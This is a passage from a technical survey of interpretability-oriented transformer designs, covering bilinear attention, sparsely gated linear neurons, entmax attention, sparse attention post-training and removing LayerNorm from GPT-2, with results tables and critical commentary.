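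$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}(q_i\cdot k_j)(q'_i\cdot k'_j)\,v_j$$

Here *i* is the current token and *j* runs over the tokens it can attend to. The weights have no shared denominator, so the weight between two tokens depends only on those two. This removes one of the two obstacles that softmax creates.

The other obstacle remains, because a weight is exactly zero only if one of its scores is zero. Bilinear heads tend to spread their attention over more tokens than softmax heads. The weights can also be negative, and a weight of 6 might come from scores of 3 and 2 or of −3 and −2. The analyst therefore has to track signs, as in a SwiGLU neuron.

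Each score multiplies two token vectors, so an attention weight has four factors and the value adds a fifth. This makes the whole layer a polynomial of degree 5, while a bilinear MLP layer has degree 2. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) combine both kinds of layer into *bilinear transformers*, or tensor transformers. A tensor is a table of numbers that can have more than two indices. The weights of a bilinear MLP layer form a tensor with three indices, two for the inputs and one for the output.

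### Tensor transformers with 500 million parameters

In January 2026, one of that paper's co-authors tested how well tensor transformers perform by training four models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLP layers with softmax or bilinear attention. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data than the standard one to reach a loss of 3.0. Swapping the MLP layers made almost no difference, so nearly all of the increase came from changing the attention.

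Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, 4% more data at this size and loss lowers the loss by only about 0.01 nats, which is within the variation between random seeds that Narang and colleagues measured. With only one model of each kind, the true difference could be zero or several times larger. The researcher estimates that bilinear attention is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. They doubt that companies would use tensor transformers for frontier models if the penalty were around 50%.

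The second set of queries and keys gave the bilinear attention models about 10% more parameters, which may have helped them. As a fairer baseline, the researcher tried differential attention, a published design that also uses extra queries and keys. It did far worse than ordinary softmax attention, possibly because of unsuitable settings or a bug, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra parameters helped.

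Tuning probably had the opposite effect. The code came from a project that optimizes the training of standard models the size of GPT-2 Small, and at that size the tensor models did much worse than the standard one. The researcher thinks it more likely that the settings suited softmax attention best at the size they were tuned for than that tensor models improve with scale. Separating the two explanations would require tuning both designs at several sizes.

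The 4% figure also leaves out differences in speed. Softmax attention ran much faster because it used highly optimized GPU code, but the researcher compared the models as if every step took the same time. A developer using the same code would see a larger penalty in training time.

With better code, bilinear attention could be faster on long texts. The product of two scores equals a single dot product between longer vectors:

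$$(q\cdot k)(q'\cdot k')=(q\otimes q')\cdot(k\otimes k')$$

Here ⊗ means listing every product of an entry of one vector with an entry of the other. If each head has dimension *d*, the resulting vectors have *d*² entries. The model can keep a running sum over the keys and values instead of comparing every pair of tokens, so computation for a text of *n* tokens grows as *nd*³ instead of *n*²*d*. This saves computation when *n* is greater than *d*². For *d* = 128, the researcher gave the break-even point as about 1,600 tokens, but 128² is 16,384. Texts must therefore be about ten times longer than stated before bilinear attention saves computation, even if constant factors are equal.

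Above the same length, bilinear attention also becomes less flexible than softmax attention, because its matrix of weights between all pairs of tokens can have rank at most *d*², a limit that softmax attention doesn't have.

### Sparsely gated linear neurons

Schug also removes the activation function but has the model select a few neurons for each token. The layer has 16 parallel channels, each with its own large pool of neurons. With 10,000 neurons per channel, a token would pass through one channel as follows:

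1. A small gating network compresses the token's vector to 128 numbers and computes two lists of 100 scores from them.
2. Each neuron corresponds to one pair of entries, one from each list, and its score is their sum. The 200 scores thus cover all 10,000 neurons.
3. The network keeps the eight neurons with the highest scores. It only has to compare 64 pairs, because the best eight must come from the top eight entries of each list.
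4. Each selected neuron multiplies its input weights by the token's vector, scales the result by its score, and writes to the residual stream.

If $g_i$ is the score of neuron *i* and *z* is the layer's input, the channel computes

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{selected}} g_i\,(w_i^{\text{in}}\cdot z)\,w_i^{\text{out}}$$

Once the scores are fixed, the rest of the computation is a linear map with rank at most 8, or 128 for all the channels together. But the scores are linear functions of *z*, so if the analyst fixes only which neurons are selected, the layer is a bilinear layer with few neurons. A complete explanation also has to cover how those neurons are selected.

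Schug compared the new layer with GELU and SwiGLU layers, a standard mixture of experts, and PEER, an earlier design whose experts are also single neurons. The comparison used four isoFLOP budgets from 10<sup>17</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs and models of up to 4 billion parameters. The new layer was competitive at every budget, but the sparse designs did better than the dense ones, so much of its advantage over SwiGLU may come from sparsity rather than linearity.

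To test linearity directly, Schug added activation functions to the selected neurons in a 1.2-billion-parameter model at the largest budget. The measure was perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss:

| Activation function | Perplexity | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.19 | 2.90 |
| Swish | 20.64 | 3.03 |
| GELU | 20.84 | 3.04 |
| ReLU | 21.09 | 3.05 |

Adding a nonlinearity raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.15 nats, far more than changing the random seed usually does. Schug concludes that the selection step already makes the layer nonlinear enough. ReLU may also raise the loss by switching off some of the few selected neurons. The result does not hold for dense layers, where removing the Swish slightly raises the loss.

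TinyLlama's original training used more than 3,000 times as much compute as the largest budget tested, so how the design performs at the scale of modern models is an open question. The comparison equalizes compute but not memory, because the model has to store every neuron in the pool even though it uses less than 0.1% of them on each token.

The interpretability study used only a far smaller model trained on children's stories. Schug treated the selected neurons' scores as a fingerprint of the computation on each token and compared fingerprints across stories. Characters' names had similar fingerprints, close to those of pronouns. The nearest matches for "dog" included other animals, but those for "wore" had no clear connection.

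Schug then tested whether the selection affected the model's predictions by giving the model, in sentences such as "The turtle was slow", the scores from a sentence about a different noun. This moved its prediction only moderately toward the other noun's adjective. The selected neurons evidently carry some of the model's knowledge, but Schug did not test whether people understand them better than the neurons of a standard model.

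### What stays hard to analyze

Each added bilinear MLP layer doubles the maximum degree of the polynomial, so two layers can multiply four input entries together and twelve can multiply 4,096. Pearce and colleagues broke down a two-layer image model by treating each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction for the first. In a model of width 300, this gives up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors for each output, and with four layers it would give up to 8.1 billion.

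Some properties of the whole polynomial can be calculated without writing out its terms, because the number of stored weights grows only in proportion to depth. Dooms and colleagues developed an algorithm that ranks the directions between layers by their importance to the whole network. In a three-layer classifier of house numbers, they could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. The first two layers were almost linear, so they could trace the features back to recognizable digits. Their bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to interpret.

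Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the same property to measure how similar two models are from their weights alone. Their measure equals the average similarity of the models' outputs over random, normally distributed inputs. They tested it on an image classifier trained to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. The classifier's accuracy on normal pictures did not reveal this behavior, and comparing its outputs on those pictures before and after this training revealed little. With the weight-based measure, they found a clearer difference and traced it to the output for 9.

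This result is useful for safety because the analyst did not need to know about the diamond. But the method is better at detecting a change than at identifying the components responsible. The largest test used a two-layer language model with bilinear attention and no MLP layers. Random inputs also don't look much like text, so some of the differences between two language models may never matter in use.

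Normalization remains an obstacle too. Dividing a bilinear MLP layer's input by a number *r* divides its output by *r*², so the eigenvectors and their relative contributions stay the same within that layer. But the output is then added to an undivided residual stream, and *r* differs for every token, so the model as a whole is no longer a polynomial. Dooms and colleagues avoided this by dividing by an average over many inputs, which they could merge into the weights after training. The 500-million-parameter models kept RMSNorm and also normalized their queries and keys.

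Schug's design leaves attention and normalization unchanged. If the analyst fixes the attention weights, the normalization divisors and the neurons' scores for one input, everything before the final softmax becomes a single linear map plus a constant. But the analyst still has to explain how the model computed the fixed quantities.

Even without these obstacles, simpler mathematics may not be enough to make a model interpretable. Months after training the 500-million-parameter models, the same researcher still found it very difficult to work out how tensor transformers much smaller than these perform a language task, and could not yet interpret one the size of GPT-2 Small.

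## Sparsemax and entmax attention in place of softmax

Sparsemax and entmax set the attention weights of low-scoring tokens to exactly zero, so an analyst can list every token a head used. Softmax never produces exact zeros, and bilinear attention almost never does. In models with 1 billion parameters, entmax matches softmax on standard tasks and does better on long texts, but it seems to need a different position encoding from the one most current models use. Knowing which tokens a head used does not by itself explain the model's output. The best evidence that exact zeros make circuits smaller comes from a related method, which removes attention connections from a trained model.

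### The threshold that produces zeros

For a list of attention scores *z*, the α-entmax weights are

$$\alpha\text{-entmax}(z)_i=\max\big(0,\;(\alpha-1)z_i-\tau\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The threshold τ is the one number that makes the weights sum to 1. A token gets zero weight if (α − 1)$z_i$ is at or below τ. When α = 2, the exponent is 1 and the function is *sparsemax*, which subtracts τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero. As α approaches 1, the weights approach those of softmax.

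An equivalent definition makes it clearer where the zeros come from. The weights are the probabilities *p* that maximize

$$\sum_j p_jz_j+\frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\sum_j\big(p_j-p_j^{\alpha}\big)$$

The first term favors high-scoring tokens, and the second is an entropy that favors spreading the weight. For softmax, the second term is the Shannon entropy, which rises infinitely steeply as a weight leaves zero, so every token gets some weight. For α above 1, the slope at zero is finite, so a token with a low enough score gets zero weight.

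Take three tokens with scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5:

| Function | Weight for 1.0 | Weight for 0.6 | Weight for −0.5 | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.12 | – |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.002 | −0.299 |
| Sparsemax | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.3 |

Sparsemax subtracts 0.3 from the scores, which gives 0.7, 0.3 and −0.8, and sets the last to zero. 1.5-entmax halves the scores, subtracts τ and squares the results. The third token's halved score is only slightly above τ. If its original score were −0.6, its weight would be exactly zero, and lowering the score further would not change any of the weights.

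No weight can exceed 1, so τ is at least (α − 1) times the highest score, minus 1. Any token scoring at least 1/(α − 1) below the highest therefore gets zero weight. That distance is 1 for sparsemax and 2 for 1.5-entmax. In the earlier example of a head that scores one token at 8 and a thousand others at 0, both functions give the first token all the weight.

Softmax also makes each weight depend on every visible token's score. Entmax reduces this problem because its threshold depends only on the scores of the tokens above it, so an analyst can ignore the rest. The weights of the tokens above the threshold still depend on each other.

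### First results in translation

Martins and Astudillo introduced sparsemax in 2016, and Peters and colleagues generalized it to α-entmax in 2019 for recurrent translation models. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (Correia, Niculae and Martins, 2019) then used entmax in transformers. On four translation tasks, the BLEU scores of 1.5-entmax models, which measure overlap with human translations, ranged from 0.1 points below those of softmax models to 0.6 points above. The 1.5-entmax models trained at 90% of the speed of the softmax models.

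In another version, each head learned its own α between 1 and 2. It scored 0.1 to 0.9 points above softmax but trained at 75% of its speed. In the translation model's encoder, some heads became almost as sparse as sparsemax, while others stayed close to softmax. Decoder heads learned denser attention. Correia and colleagues suspect that a head limited to earlier tokens loses too much if it ignores many of them. If so, sparse attention would be a problem for language models, in which every head has this limit, but later results with 1.5-entmax do not support this concern.

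### Long texts and position encodings

Softmax attention becomes less focused as a text grows. In the same example, the high-scoring token's share falls from 75% to about 3% when the number of other tokens rises from 1,000 to 100,000. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) prove in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that if the scores stay within fixed limits, softmax weights approach an even spread as the text gets longer. Entmax can avoid this because a token below the threshold takes no weight from the others.

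Entmax can also ignore too much. In a longer text the scores tend to cover a wider range, so more of them fall below the threshold, including some that matter. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by a factor that depends on the text's length *n*:

$$\delta+\beta(\log n)^{\gamma}$$

Each head learns how to set this factor. On a recall task with artificial data, a model trained on 64-token sequences was 95.3% accurate on sequences of 65,000 tokens. The gains on ordinary text are smaller.

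Position encoding matters more with entmax than with softmax, because changing a token's score can reduce its weight to exactly zero. Most current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. A simpler scheme, ALiBi, lowers the score between two tokens in proportion to their distance. With entmax, this puts a hard limit on how far back a head can attend. If a head subtracts 0.1 per token of distance and its scores otherwise differ by at most 10, 1.5-entmax gives zero weight to everything 120 or more tokens back. An analyst could then rule out distant tokens without running the model on them. The best-performing entmax models use NAPE, in which half the heads in each layer use ALiBi and the other half have no position encoding.

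### Models with 1 billion parameters

The most thorough comparison with softmax in language models is by Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), in *ADASPLASH-2*. They trained models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using softmax or 1.5-entmax with each of the two position encodings. They also made long-text versions, which were trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens for the last 10 billion tokens of training. The table gives results for the 1-billion-parameter models. Its scores on RULER, a set of tests on long texts, are for the long-text versions.

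| Attention | Position encoding | Average accuracy on nine tasks | LAMBADA perplexity | RULER at 4,000 tokens | RULER at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | RoPE | 52.5% | 15.01 | 51.4 | 27.3 |
| Entmax | RoPE | 51.2% | 15.76 | 49.3 | 23.4 |
| Softmax | NAPE | 53.0% | 11.97 | 48.1 | 36.8 |
| Entmax | NAPE | 53.1% | 11.42 | 54.7 | 39.4 |

With NAPE, entmax and softmax perform equally well on the nine tasks, with no large drop like the one Zhao and colleagues found with sigmoid attention. With RoPE, entmax is 1.3 points worse than softmax, which is more than the random variation Zhao and colleagues measured in a similar average.

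The LAMBADA perplexities are the closest thing to a loss that the paper reports. In nats, entmax is about 0.05 worse than softmax with RoPE and 0.05 better with NAPE. These differences do not mean much, because LAMBADA tests only the last word of each passage and because both differences reverse in the long-text versions, where entmax is 0.15 nats better with RoPE and 0.08 worse with NAPE. Estimating an effective size multiplier would require the loss on ordinary text.

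The evidence that entmax works poorly with RoPE is also less clear than the table suggests. At 350 million parameters, entmax with RoPE scored 47.7% on the nine tasks and softmax 47.3%. The long-text versions with RoPE were also about equal on these tasks. But entmax with RoPE was 2 to 6 points worse on RULER at every length tested. A developer who wants entmax should therefore probably change the position encoding too, which in these experiments did not make softmax worse on the nine tasks either.

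Entmax had its clearest advantage in learning from examples in a long prompt. With NAPE and 32,000 tokens of examples, it scored 62.2% and softmax scored 46.1%. On RULER, entmax was better at tracking variables and finding the most frequent words. It was worse at some kinds of retrieval, such as finding one key among many similar ones, where it scored 12% and softmax scored 30% at 4,000 tokens. The published scores are for one model of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

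### Training speed

Entmax used to be slow because finding τ takes several passes over the scores, while computing softmax's denominator takes only one. AdaSplash-2, the GPU code behind these models, first sorts the scores into a histogram with eight bins. This gives an estimate within 1/8 of τ, and one or two more steps usually find the exact value. The code also skips any block of 64 by 64 token pairs whose weights are all zero.

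The speed therefore depends on how many blocks are empty. AdaSplash-2 was at least as fast as FlashAttention-2, a highly optimized program for softmax attention, when more than about 60% of blocks were empty, and more than twice as fast when nearly all were. It took longer than softmax attention to compute the outputs but less time to compute the gradients, which account for most of the work in training.

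These timings probably make entmax look faster than it would be in a whole model. Gonçalves and colleagues based their timings for different text lengths on a single layer, which they chose because it had many empty blocks. At 4,000 tokens, the heads without position encoding were still fairly dense. On the newest GPUs, entmax would also have to be compared with later versions of FlashAttention that use features specific to those chips.

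### Generating text with EntmaxKV

When a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory and rereads them for every new token. Entmax attention can skip the values of tokens with zero weight, but a simple implementation has to read all the keys to identify those tokens. At 1 million tokens, this made entmax attention take about twice as long as softmax attention.

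Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso (2026), in *EntmaxKV*, avoid most of this reading. Their program divides the stored tokens into pages and keeps a short summary of each page's keys, including their average and spread. For each new token, it does the following:

1. Estimate τ from the summaries.
2. Select the pages likely to contain a token above the threshold.
3. Read only those pages and compute entmax attention over them.

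If the selected pages contain every token with a nonzero weight, the result is exactly the same as with the full memory. With softmax, leaving out any token changes the result.

At 1 million tokens, attention took 3.6 milliseconds. This was 2.9 times as fast as full softmax attention, 5.5 times as fast as full entmax attention, and more than twice as fast as a softmax method that reads only selected pages. The timings exclude the rest of the model and the initial processing of the prompt, so the whole model would speed up by less.

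On RULER at 32,000 tokens, the 1-billion-parameter softmax model scored 34.7 with its full memory and 8.8 when it could read only 1,024 tokens at a time. The entmax model scored 38.5 with its full memory and 36.2 with the same limit. It scored 41.2 with EntmaxKV's estimated threshold, which sets no fixed limit.

In practice, the selection misses a few tokens. On data from six of the RULER tasks, EntmaxKV found 99.88% of the tokens with nonzero weights while reading about a third of the memory. The attention layer's output was off by 0.5% on average and 6.4% at worst. An analyst who wants a complete list of the tokens a head used should run the model with its full memory.

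### Converting a softmax model to entmax

Gonçalves and colleagues also converted their 1-billion-parameter softmax model with NAPE to entmax after training it on 50 billion tokens. They kept the weights, replaced softmax with 1.5-entmax in every head at once, and trained the model on 10 billion more tokens.

| Model | Total training tokens | Average accuracy on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 50 billion | 53.0% |
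| Converted, no further training | 50 billion | 42.2% |
| Converted | 51 billion | 52.9% |
| Converted | 52 billion | 53.0% |
| Converted | 60 billion | 53.5% |
| Softmax throughout | 60 billion | 53.7% |
| Entmax throughout | 60 billion | 54.4% |

The swap lowered the score by almost 11 points at first, but further training on 1 billion tokens, 2% of the original amount, recovered nearly all of them. The fair comparison is the softmax model trained for 60 billion tokens, which scores 0.2 points higher than the converted one. Word prediction on LAMBADA recovered a little less fully, from 31.3% after the swap to 47.4%, compared with 48.5% for softmax. The remaining loss is much smaller than in the conversions to ReLU described earlier, although those models were larger and the tasks were different.

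The researchers tried this only with NAPE, because entmax seemed to work less well with RoPE. They note that models with other position encodings might need another stage of adaptation. Most existing models use RoPE, so someone who wants to convert one has little evidence to guide them.

### Whether attention weights explain outputs

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against the common practice of reading attention weights as a measure of how much each word mattered to the output. They mostly studied recurrent networks with one attention layer on top, trained to classify texts or answer questions. They reasoned that if the weights explained the outputs, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to different outputs.

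Attention weights did not reliably match other measures of word importance, and changing them did not reliably change the prediction. On movie reviews, the weights had a rank correlation of 0.37 with a measure based on gradients and about 0.3 with a measure based on removing one word at a time. In one negative review, the network gave much of its attention to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found very different weights that favored "was" and gave the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the prediction for this review by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

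The correlation rose to about 0.65 with a simpler network that processed each word separately before attention. This suggests that much of the mismatch arises because each position's vector already contains information from other words. A head can attend to the position of "waste" and pick up information about the whole sentence. In a transformer, the residual stream at each position also contains information from other words after the first attention layer.

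*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately from the network that computes them, so a network might never produce the alternative weights itself. But when Wiegreffe and Pinter trained new networks to attend differently, they too found some that made similar predictions. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate was mostly about simple classifiers with a single attention mechanism, and its results may not carry over to transformers with many layers.

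Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights of exactly zero make a model easier to interpret. They trained recurrent and transformer classifiers on three tasks, using softmax and sparse alternatives. They measured how widely the influence on each position's vector was spread over the input words, on a scale from 0 (one word) to 1 (all words equally). The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, and sparsemax lowered most of them only slightly. On movie reviews, attention agreed less with the importance of input words as it became sparser.

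Meister and colleagues also report a negative correlation between the sparsity setting and how evenly importance is spread over the input words. They read this as showing that sparser attention spreads importance more widely, but a negative correlation would normally mean the opposite. They conclude that sparse attention may identify the internal vectors that matter, but not a small set of input words.

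Identifying the internal vectors is already useful for circuit analysis, because the analyst wants to know which positions a head reads from and then explains separately how the information got there. An attention weight of exactly zero rules out a connection. These experiments did not measure whether that makes circuits smaller, and the studies of entmax in language models measured performance and speed.

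### Removing connections after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did measure circuits. They kept softmax but added a gate for each pair of tokens:

$$\text{weight}_{ij}=A_{ij}\cdot\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)_{\!j}$$

The gate $A_{ij}$ is 1 with probability sigmoid($q_i\cdot k_j$) and otherwise 0. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while holding the loss near a chosen target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the target and decreases when it is above.

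Unlike entmax weights, the gated weights do not have to sum to 1, so a head can attend to nothing. Softmax heads with nothing useful to attend to often put their weight on the first token, but this mostly disappeared after the sparse training. One remaining obstacle is that the softmax comes before the gate, so tokens behind closed gates still affect the other weights through the denominator.

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Share of connections left |
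|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

In GPT-2, that leaves fewer than ten connections per head in a 64-token passage. Both models ended within 0.01 nats of their target loss. An increase of 0.04 nats is large for a 7-billion-parameter model, though Draye and colleagues describe the result as keeping the original loss. By Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a model with that increase performs like a standard one about 44% smaller. For GPT-2, the increase of 0.02 nats corresponds to a model about 8% smaller. These increases are measured against the original models, not against copies trained further on the same text. The researchers chose the targets, and a stricter one would reduce the increase in loss but require longer training.

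A smaller test had a better baseline. It compared two 1-billion-parameter Llama models, one with gates and one without, each trained on 5 billion tokens of longer texts. The gated model kept about 0.4% of its connections and had a similar loss. On two tests of finding a fact in a long text, the models' scores differed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

To compare circuits, the researchers looked for the fewest heads or connections that accounted for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. For copying a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse one needed 9. On the other tasks, such as working out which of two people receives a gift, circuits in the sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections. The reduction in heads is more informative, since a model with so few connections is almost certain to have fewer connections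 in its circuits.

The sparse model was also easier to study with cross-layer transcoders, which approximate the MLP layers and are related to sparse autoencoders. To explain how one feature affected another, an analyst had to consider 3.4 times fewer heads on average. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the information from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Such an analysis took minutes to compute instead of hours.

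*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, names the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main limitation. A small research group could do this training, which took two weeks on a single GPU for OLMo-7B. A greater difficulty is that fine-tuning changes how the model works. On two tasks, only 40–50% of the most important heads in the sparse GPT-2 were also among the most important in the original. Individual connections overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads. The smaller circuits therefore explain the sparse model, and an analyst can't assume that the original computes its answers the same way.

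## Removing LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues removed every LayerNorm from trained GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss rose by 0.01 to 0.07 nats compared with models that had the same further training but kept LayerNorm. Direct logit attribution, which estimates how much one component adds to a logit, became exact, but another common analysis technique did not improve. The models also became overconfident. Nobody appears to have published the same experiment on a large model with RMSNorm. Developers have trained models of up to 70 billion parameters without normalization from the start, but only by replacing it with another nonlinear function.

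### Turning LayerNorm into a linear map

The only nonlinear step in LayerNorm is the division by σ, which differs from token to token. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced σ in GPT-2 Small with a constant, its average over many tokens. Baroni and colleagues call the result FakeLN:

$$\text{FakeLN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying *x* by a fixed matrix *M*, which has 1 − 1/*n* on the diagonal and −1/*n* everywhere else. If the next layer multiplies by *W* and adds *b*, the two steps merge into one:

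$$\text{FakeLN}(x)\,W+b=x\left(\tfrac{1}{\bar\sigma}M\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,W\right)+(\beta W+b)$$

The analyst stores the matrix in large brackets as the next layer's weights, and the normalization layer disappears. (The extra LayerNorm in softmax linear unit models is a separate problem, and GPT-2 doesn't have one.)

A constant can plausibly replace σ because σ varies little between ordinary tokens, though it is much larger for the first token of a text and for the end-of-text token. But the trained model depends on dividing by the exact σ. When Heimersheim froze σ in all layers at once, the loss either overflowed or stayed far above 20 nats, whereas guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats.

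### Removing one layer at a time

Heimersheim found that the model could recover if the layers were frozen one after another, with some training in between. The whole process took about 1,000 steps, or 500 million tokens, and two hours on one GPU. Baroni and colleagues shortened it and extended it to the larger GPT-2 models. They treat the LayerNorm before each attention layer as two, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, because this made training more stable. GPT-2 Small then has 37 normalization steps to remove, and GPT-2 XL has 145. The order is as follows:

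1. Train briefly with LayerNorm intact (20 steps for Small, 50 for XL).
2. Freeze σ before the MLP layer of the first block, train for a few steps, and continue block by block. The interval is 2 steps for Small and 4 for XL.
3. Do the same for the queries and keys.
4. Do the same for the values, with longer intervals (3 steps for Small, 6 for XL).
5. Freeze the final LayerNorm, before the unembedding. This happens at step 104 for Small and step 722 for XL.
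6. Continue training without any normalization.

The larger models often failed during this process because their gradients exploded, either over several steps or in a single one. This happened most often while the researchers were freezing the LayerNorms for the values. FakeLN's output, before γ and β, is σ/σ̄ times as large as LayerNorm's, so a token whose σ is ten times the average enters the next layer ten times as strongly as it would with LayerNorm. If σ̄ is out of date, the same happens to every token on a smaller scale.

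Baroni and colleagues made two changes to reduce these mismatches. Heimersheim had computed the averages in advance from 16 text samples, but σ drifts during training, so Baroni's group recomputed the average on every batch and fixed it only at removal. For Large and XL, they used a running average over recent batches to make the estimate less noisy.

The other change was an extra loss term, which mainly affects the first token:

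$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\cdot\text{average of }(\sigma_t-\hat\sigma)^2$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the stream for token *t* just before the final LayerNorm. The target $\hat\sigma$ is the average over all tokens except first tokens and end-of-text tokens. The penalty still covers those tokens, so it pushes their standard deviations toward the average. Heimersheim handled them with a separate constant, which had to be phased out at the end. An early version of the newer method without the extra loss worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

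Even with these changes, Large and XL needed considerable tuning. The final XL run took 26 GPU-hours, compared with 14 for a model that kept LayerNorm and trained for the same number of steps. XL needed about 2.6 times as many tokens as Small, although it has 12 times as many parameters. Baroni and colleagues take this slow growth as a sign that LayerNorm can feasibly be removed from larger models, but they measured it on only four models from one family.

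### The right baseline

Heimersheim's results for GPT-2 Small show why the original model is a misleading baseline. The further training used OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's own training data. The Pile is a more varied collection that includes code and legal documents.

| GPT-2 Small | Loss on OpenWebText | Loss on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.095 | 2.856 |
| 1,000 more steps, LayerNorm kept | 2.989 | 2.880 |
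| 1,000 more steps, LayerNorm removed | 3.014 | 2.926 |

Removing LayerNorm raises the loss by 0.025 nats on OpenWebText and 0.046 on the Pile, compared with a model that was also trained further but kept LayerNorm. Compared with the original model, the loss is 0.081 nats lower on OpenWebText and 0.070 higher on the Pile, but these figures include the effect of the further training, which adapts a model to OpenWebText and makes it slightly worse on other text.

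Heimersheim's best run reached a lower loss, 3.000 on OpenWebText, by using a different learning-rate schedule. The model that kept LayerNorm improved even more with that schedule, to 2.966, widening the gap to 0.034 nats. On the Pile, the gap was 0.050 nats. Heimersheim estimates that a gap of 0.05 nats makes the 117-million-parameter model (by the older count) perform like one with 93 million, and does not expect developers of production models to accept that loss in performance.

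The choice of baseline matters for Baroni and colleagues' results too. They report the gap between each model and whichever other version did best, which on their filtered version of the Pile is always the original. For GPT-2 Large, that gap is 0.081 nats, but it is only 0.009 when the baseline is the model that had the same further training. For XL, the increase is 0.025 nats on OpenWebText and 0.017 on the filtered Pile, consistent with the figure of about 0.03 in their summary.

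The gap in nats is smaller for XL than for Small, but by Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, both models perform like standard ones a little over a fifth smaller. Longer training did not close the gap in Baroni and colleagues' experiments. Removing LayerNorm more slowly might reduce it, since Heimersheim's gap for Small on OpenWebText was at most half of theirs.

Removing LayerNorm can also cause rare but extreme failures. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 nats, although its median loss was close to the original's. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused the high average. They contained characters such as tabs and form feeds in combinations missing from OpenWebText, and the loss on single tokens reached 5 million nats. A final LayerNorm prevents this because its output has a nearly fixed length, which limits the size of the logits. When a constant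 divisor replaces it, an unusual token can make the logits arbitrarily large. Anyone who removes LayerNorm should therefore test the model on text unlike the data used for the removal, and check the worst cases as well as the average.

### Removing all layers gradually

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, avoid the sudden jumps by fading out all the layers together. Each layer computes a mixture of LayerNorm and a linear map:

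$$g\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+(1-g)\,c\,(x-\mu)\odot\tilde\gamma+\beta$$

The number *g* starts at 1 and falls smoothly to 0, at the same rate in every layer. The constant *c* serves as 1/σ̄. The researchers set *c* just before *g* starts to fall, so that the two parts of the mixture match as closely as possible.

They treat the final LayerNorm separately because it also prevents the model from lowering its loss simply by lengthening the stream. If the correct token already has the highest logit, multiplying all the logits by 2 raises its probability and lowers the loss. Lengthening the stream would scale up the logits in this way, but the final LayerNorm cancels the change in length. Without this LayerNorm, the logits grew rapidly during training. An extra loss that holds the stream's scale at a fixed value largely stopped the growth. Baroni and colleagues' extra loss does not fix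 the scale, because its target is an average that can move as the model trains.

The table gives losses on OpenWebText for all four GPT-2 models. The last three columns are increases over the model trained further with LayerNorm kept.

| GPT-2 model | Loss with LayerNorm kept | Removed one at a time | Faded out, final layer kept | All faded out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | +0.067 | +0.046 | +0.056 |
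| Medium | 2.739 | +0.025 | +0.016 | +0.033 |
| Large | 2.624 | +0.014 | +0.004 | −0.001 |
| XL | 2.480 | +0.025 | +0.035 | +0.051 |

When the final LayerNorm was kept, fading did better than removing the LayerNorms one at a time in the three smaller models but worse in XL. When all the LayerNorms were faded out, it did better only in Small and Large. Each figure comes from a single model, so differences of a few thousandths of a nat mean little. However, the faded XL models avoided the extreme failures on the Pile, with average losses of 2.53 and 2.65, compared with 2.47 for the model that kept LayerNorm.

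Keeping the final LayerNorm is safer, but exact direct logit attribution requires removing it because it sits between the residual stream and the logits.

### Direct logit attribution becomes exact

Direct logit attribution passes a component's output through the final LayerNorm and the unembedding on its own, with σ held at its value for the whole stream. The true direct effect of a component *c* on the logits is the change that results from subtracting it from the final stream *r*:

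$$\text{LN}(r)\,W_U-\text{LN}(r-c)\,W_U$$

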